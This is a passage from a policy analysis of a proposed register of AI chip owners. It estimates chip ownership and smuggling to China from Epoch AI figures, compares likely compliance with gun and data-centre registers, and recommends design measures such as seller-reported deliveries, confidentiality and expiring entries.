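The percentages below the first row assume a world total of about 22 million H100-equivalents, which follows from Epoch AI's statement that the smuggled chips are roughly 3% of the total. Tesla reported its own figure, which covers only training. The table leaves out Chinese-made chips and the many smaller cloud companies, known as "neoclouds". Neoclouds and government-backed projects outside the United States probably own most of the roughly one quarter of Nvidia's computing power that Epoch AI can't attribute to the largest owners. Universities and individuals own some of it too. Most individuals with a powerful graphics card probably wouldn't have to register it, because a sensible definition of an AI chip would exclude gaming hardware.

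A register of chip owners may not show who uses the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI used an estimated 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, about 8% of the world total, but the register would mostly list those chips under Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Ownership itself can be unclear. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that outside investors own part of some data centres through joint ventures, and that chips can serve as collateral for loans.

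Any national register would have trouble covering chips held abroad. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI computing power produced since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found similar shares, 75% for the United States and 15% for China, in a dataset limited to large systems. An American register could therefore cover most of the world's AI computing power directly, but it would have to rely on export law or foreign governments for the rest.

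The number of smuggled chips is much less certain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated it in two ways. One method started with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and press reports allege went missing or reached China, then scaled that figure up because most smuggling probably goes unnoticed. The other multiplied the number of vendors on China's grey market by the volume each one sells. The combined estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents (90% confidence interval: 290,000 to 1.6 million), or about 466,000 chips.

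CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 169,000. Epoch AI modelled its vendor calculation on the think tank's, so the two figures support each other less than independent estimates would. Customs data are a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Not all the buyers are companies, since C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified direct purchases by Chinese universities and research institutions as one of three likely routes.

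The number of chips that should be registered is easier to estimate than the number of guns. Epoch AI could check its model against Nvidia's statement that it had shipped seven million chips from its two main recent generations by October 2025. In New York and Connecticut, no gun manufacturer's records settled how many guns should have been registered. But the top of the range for smuggled chips is more than five times the bottom, so that estimate is about as uncertain as the ones for guns, and a register would have the most trouble finding these chips.

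### Why compliance should be higher than for guns

Large companies would find it hard to hide chips. A listed company's accounts include its equipment, so hiding 10,000 chips worth $30,000 or more each would mean concealing at least $300 million of assets from auditors. Registering the chips would also be easy, because software can usually read the serial numbers of all the chips in a data centre. Somebody has to copy down each rifle's serial number by hand, and 3% of the Canadian certificates that officials later checked needed a correction to the serial number.

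Sellers also know who the big customers are. Compliance was much higher among New Zealand's gun owners and American taxpayers where such records existed. But a chip maker's records may not identify the final owner. Nvidia often sells to server manufacturers, which build the chips into machines and sell them on. American prosecutors have accused employees of one such manufacturer, Supermicro, of sending $2.5 billion of servers to a pass-through company that was redirecting them to China. Server manufacturers' records could therefore be wrong in the cases a register is meant to catch.

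Owners of AI chips also depend on the vendor for software updates and repairs, so a government could make registration a condition of support. Keeping that support would matter to a cloud company, just as access to a shooting range mattered to some gun owners in Connecticut. It would matter less to buyers of smuggled servers, who already pay 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price for equipment they presumably can't send back for repair.

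The strongest evidence against high compliance by large owners is the EU's data-centre register. Only about 30% of sites reported, and several hyperscalers chose not to comply even though they had the staff and records to do so. However, they were reacting to the publication of Dutch sites' data, and most member states had no penalties. In Germany, which had them, 73% of sites reported.

Compliance with a chip register that had penalties and strict confidentiality would probably be higher than the German figure, because Germany also asked for measurements that some operators didn't have. Counting chips is easier than measuring waste heat. A large company that objected to a chip register would be more likely to challenge it in court than to hide its chips. A lawsuit could do more damage to the register than evasion, because one court order can suspend the duty to register for everyone. This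 nearly happened with the American survey of cryptocurrency miners before the government withdrew it.

### Why a register could fail where it matters

Smugglers have a strong financial reason to stay off a register. Suppose a chip costs $30,000 and resells in China for 1.5 times as much, a gain of $15,000. Epoch AI's median assumption is that authorities or journalists detect a quarter of diverted computing power. At that rate, the penalty would have to be more than $60,000 a chip for the expected penalty to exceed the gain. If only a tenth were detected, the penalty would have to be more than $150,000. This calculation ignores prison, which might deter an individual more than a shell company, but it shows why a modest fine for not registering would have no effect on smugglers.

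Sworn declarations would not help much either. The options in the Chip Security Act include company attestations, which resemble the affidavits that Illinois asked gun owners to file. A firm that has already diverted its chips can sign a false form as easily as it can ignore the request.

Inspections are better evidence, but firms must get little warning of them. Rehman, who has no legal training, points out that the act's "periodic" audits need not be random, so a firm could move incriminating equipment before inspectors arrived. The objection seems sound, although the Commerce Department could still make the visits unpredictable. Inspections can also fail to stop smuggling. One $120 million order was large enough to require a site inspection by Nvidia staff, yet Epoch AI includes its 2,400 chips in its tally of alleged smuggling.

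A few large evaders could matter more than thousands of small ones. Epoch AI attributes about 141,000 H100-equivalents to the Supermicro allegations, more than the threshold in Biden's order for a very large cluster. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. If Colossus 2 has the 1.1 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI projected for July 2026, Horinger has about 77,000, roughly half the amount in the Supermicro case. Nobody has shown that the Supermicro chips ended up in one place. If one owner did hold that many, leaving that owner off a chip register would be a much bigger problem than leaving one collector off a gun register.

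Registering honest owners could still help to find dishonest ones. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, according to press reports that Epoch AI cites. Nvidia took inventory at the company's sites and found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. The difference may have an innocent explanation, and the allegations against Megaspeed, which *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises, remain unproven. But comparing what the company bought with what it had gave investigators a specific discrepancy to pursue.

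Canadian police had no sales records to compare with their long-gun register, so they couldn't tell from a missing entry whether someone owned an unregistered gun. If a chip seller's records showed 50,000 chips delivered to a buyer who had registered none, inspectors would have a reason to visit. A chip register would therefore be more useful for tracing chips that passed through a known buyer than for finding chips already in China, where American or allied inspectors can't go.

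### How many chips would stay unregistered

A calculation with invented but plausible numbers shows why the overall compliance rate is a poor guide to the risk. Assume that there are 10 million AI chips. Large companies own 80% of them and register 99%. Smaller companies, universities and other ordinary owners have 15% and register 75%. Owners with something to hide have the remaining 5% and register 30%. Then:

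- large companies leave 80,000 chips unregistered
- smaller owners leave 375,000
- owners with something to hide leave 350,000

The overall compliance rate is 92%, higher than any gun register in the earlier cases achieved, but 805,000 chips are missing.

The assumed shares of ownership roughly match Epoch AI's estimates. CoreWeave, xAI and the five biggest owners together have about 77% of the world's computing power, though that is not the same as their share of chips, and 466,000 smuggled chips would be 4.7% of the assumed 10 million. That total is probably too low for December 2026. Nvidia alone had shipped seven million chips by October 2025, and Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026. With 20 million chips and the same rates, 1.6 million would be missing.

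The compliance rates are the least certain part, so the table replaces them with rates from the earlier cases. It compares the missing chips with the largest AI data centre at the end of 2025, an Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Epoch AI puts at 470,000 H100-equivalents. The comparison treats every chip as one H100.

| Change to the assumptions | Overall rate | Unregistered chips | Multiple of the largest data centre, end of 2025 |
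|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 805,000 | 1.7 |
| Smaller owners register 95%, as for recorded guns in New Zealand | 95% | 505,000 | 1.1 |
| Large companies also register only 95% (smaller owners 75%) | 89% | 1,125,000 | 2.4 |
| Owners with something to hide register nothing | 90% | 955,000 | 2.0 |
| Smaller owners register 30%, as EU data centres did | 85% | 1,480,000 | 3.1 |
| Lawful owners in China, with 10% of all chips, take no part | 84% | 1,555,000 | 3.3 |
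| Large and smaller companies both register 30% | 30% | 7,000,000 | 15 |

In every row, the missing chips would outnumber those in the largest data centre of a year ago. That data centre is no longer the largest, and the maximum size has been doubling about every seven months. Meta's Prometheus site had reached 760,000 H100-equivalents by May 2026, slightly less than the 805,000 missing chips. But many of the missing chips would be more powerful than an H100. If they averaged 1.4 H100-equivalents, as Epoch AI's estimate for smuggled chips implies, 805,000 chips would amount to 1.1 million H100-equivalents, about the projected size of Colossus 2. Epoch AI reckons that a laboratory with one million H100-equivalents could run dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's model from 2023, at once.

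Nobody could easily use all these chips together, however. Most of the 375,000 that smaller owners failed to register would be spread across universities and minor cloud companies, where officials could find them if they looked. Most of the 80,000 missing from the large companies would have been left out by clerical error, and they would be in data centres whose addresses are public. The danger comes from the 350,000 to 500,000 chips that owners are hiding, and even those are probably split between many buyers. The largest number of unregistered chips that one owner could plausibly have in one place would be a better measure than the overall rate.

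The large companies own so many chips that their compliance rate strongly affects the total. A fall of one percentage point in their rate would leave another 80,000 chips unregistered, as many as a 16-point fall among owners with something to hide. A government could therefore raise the overall rate by improving the records of five cooperative companies, without finding any smuggled chips. It could also raise the rate by limiting the law to lawful owners. The 5% of chips held by owners with something to hide would then leave the denominator, and compliance would rise from 92% to 95% with just as many chips unregistered.

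### Lessons for designing a register

The register should begin with sellers' records rather than a public appeal to owners. Manufacturers and server assemblers could give the regulator details of their deliveries, and the regulator could send each buyer a list of its chips to confirm or correct. New Zealand's police did something similar when they telephoned the owners of recorded guns. If this raised compliance among smaller owners from 75% to 95%, it would cut the number of missing chips by 300,000, far more than any likely gain among smugglers. Buyers who no longer have any chips should also have to reply, as American laboratories without dangerous pathogens had to, so that failing to reply would be a breach.

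The law also has to make one party responsible for each chip, to avoid the gap between operators and tenants that left many EU data-centre reports incomplete. For many AI chips, the owner, the building's operator and the user are three different companies. If the owner had to register the chips and the operator had to confirm how many are on site, the regulator would have two reports to compare.

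Owners who don't reply would need a reason to come forward later. For chips, the equivalents of New Zealand's triggering events would be resale, repair, a warranty claim or a major software update. The vendor could refuse service until the owner had registered, and lenders could check the register before accepting chips as collateral. Lawful owners that had missed the first deadline would run into these checks, but holders of smuggled chips mostly would not.

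Limiting how the data can be used would probably improve compliance among large companies more than raising penalties would. Fear of publication put off data-centre operators, and fear of confiscation put off some gun owners. The law could forbid publication and let the regulator use the data only for a few stated purposes, such as tracing diverted chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* suggests limiting the register to types or quantities of chips that raise few privacy concerns for individuals. This would also spare universities with a handful of chips much of the paperwork. But the law couldn't rule out export enforcement, which is the main purpose of the current bills, so companies that have broken export law would still have good reason to fear the register.

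The list would also need protection from spies and thieves, since it would show where the most valuable chips in the world are. New Zealand's gun buyback had a data breach even though no one attacked the system.

Keeping the register current would be harder for chips than for guns, because the stock changes so fast. CoreWeave had 53,000 chips at the end of 2023 and 250,000 a year later. An annual return filed in December 2023 would have missed nearly four fifths of the company's chips by the time the next one was due. Quarterly reports, like those in the 2024 draft rule, would reduce the error, and automatic updates from sellers would reduce it further. Each entry should expire unless the owner renews it, so that scrapped chips don't stay on the list, as scrapped drones probably did in the drone register. The regulator would have to follow up every lapsed entry, or owners could easily hide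 chips by letting their entries lapse.

Rapid growth in computing power also limits how long the retroactive part of a register will matter. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that continued, the chips that owners have today would provide about 40% of total computing power in a year and 16% in two years, even if nobody scrapped any, so a register of new sales would soon cover most computing power. *The Closing Window* suggests going further and limiting direct sales to small buyers, who would instead rent computing power from large data centres. But if governments started registering new sales a year later, they would have to register about 2.5 times as much computing power retroactively.

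Registration would be more contentious if governments later used it to confine chips to licensed sites, which could lead owners to claim compensation under takings law.
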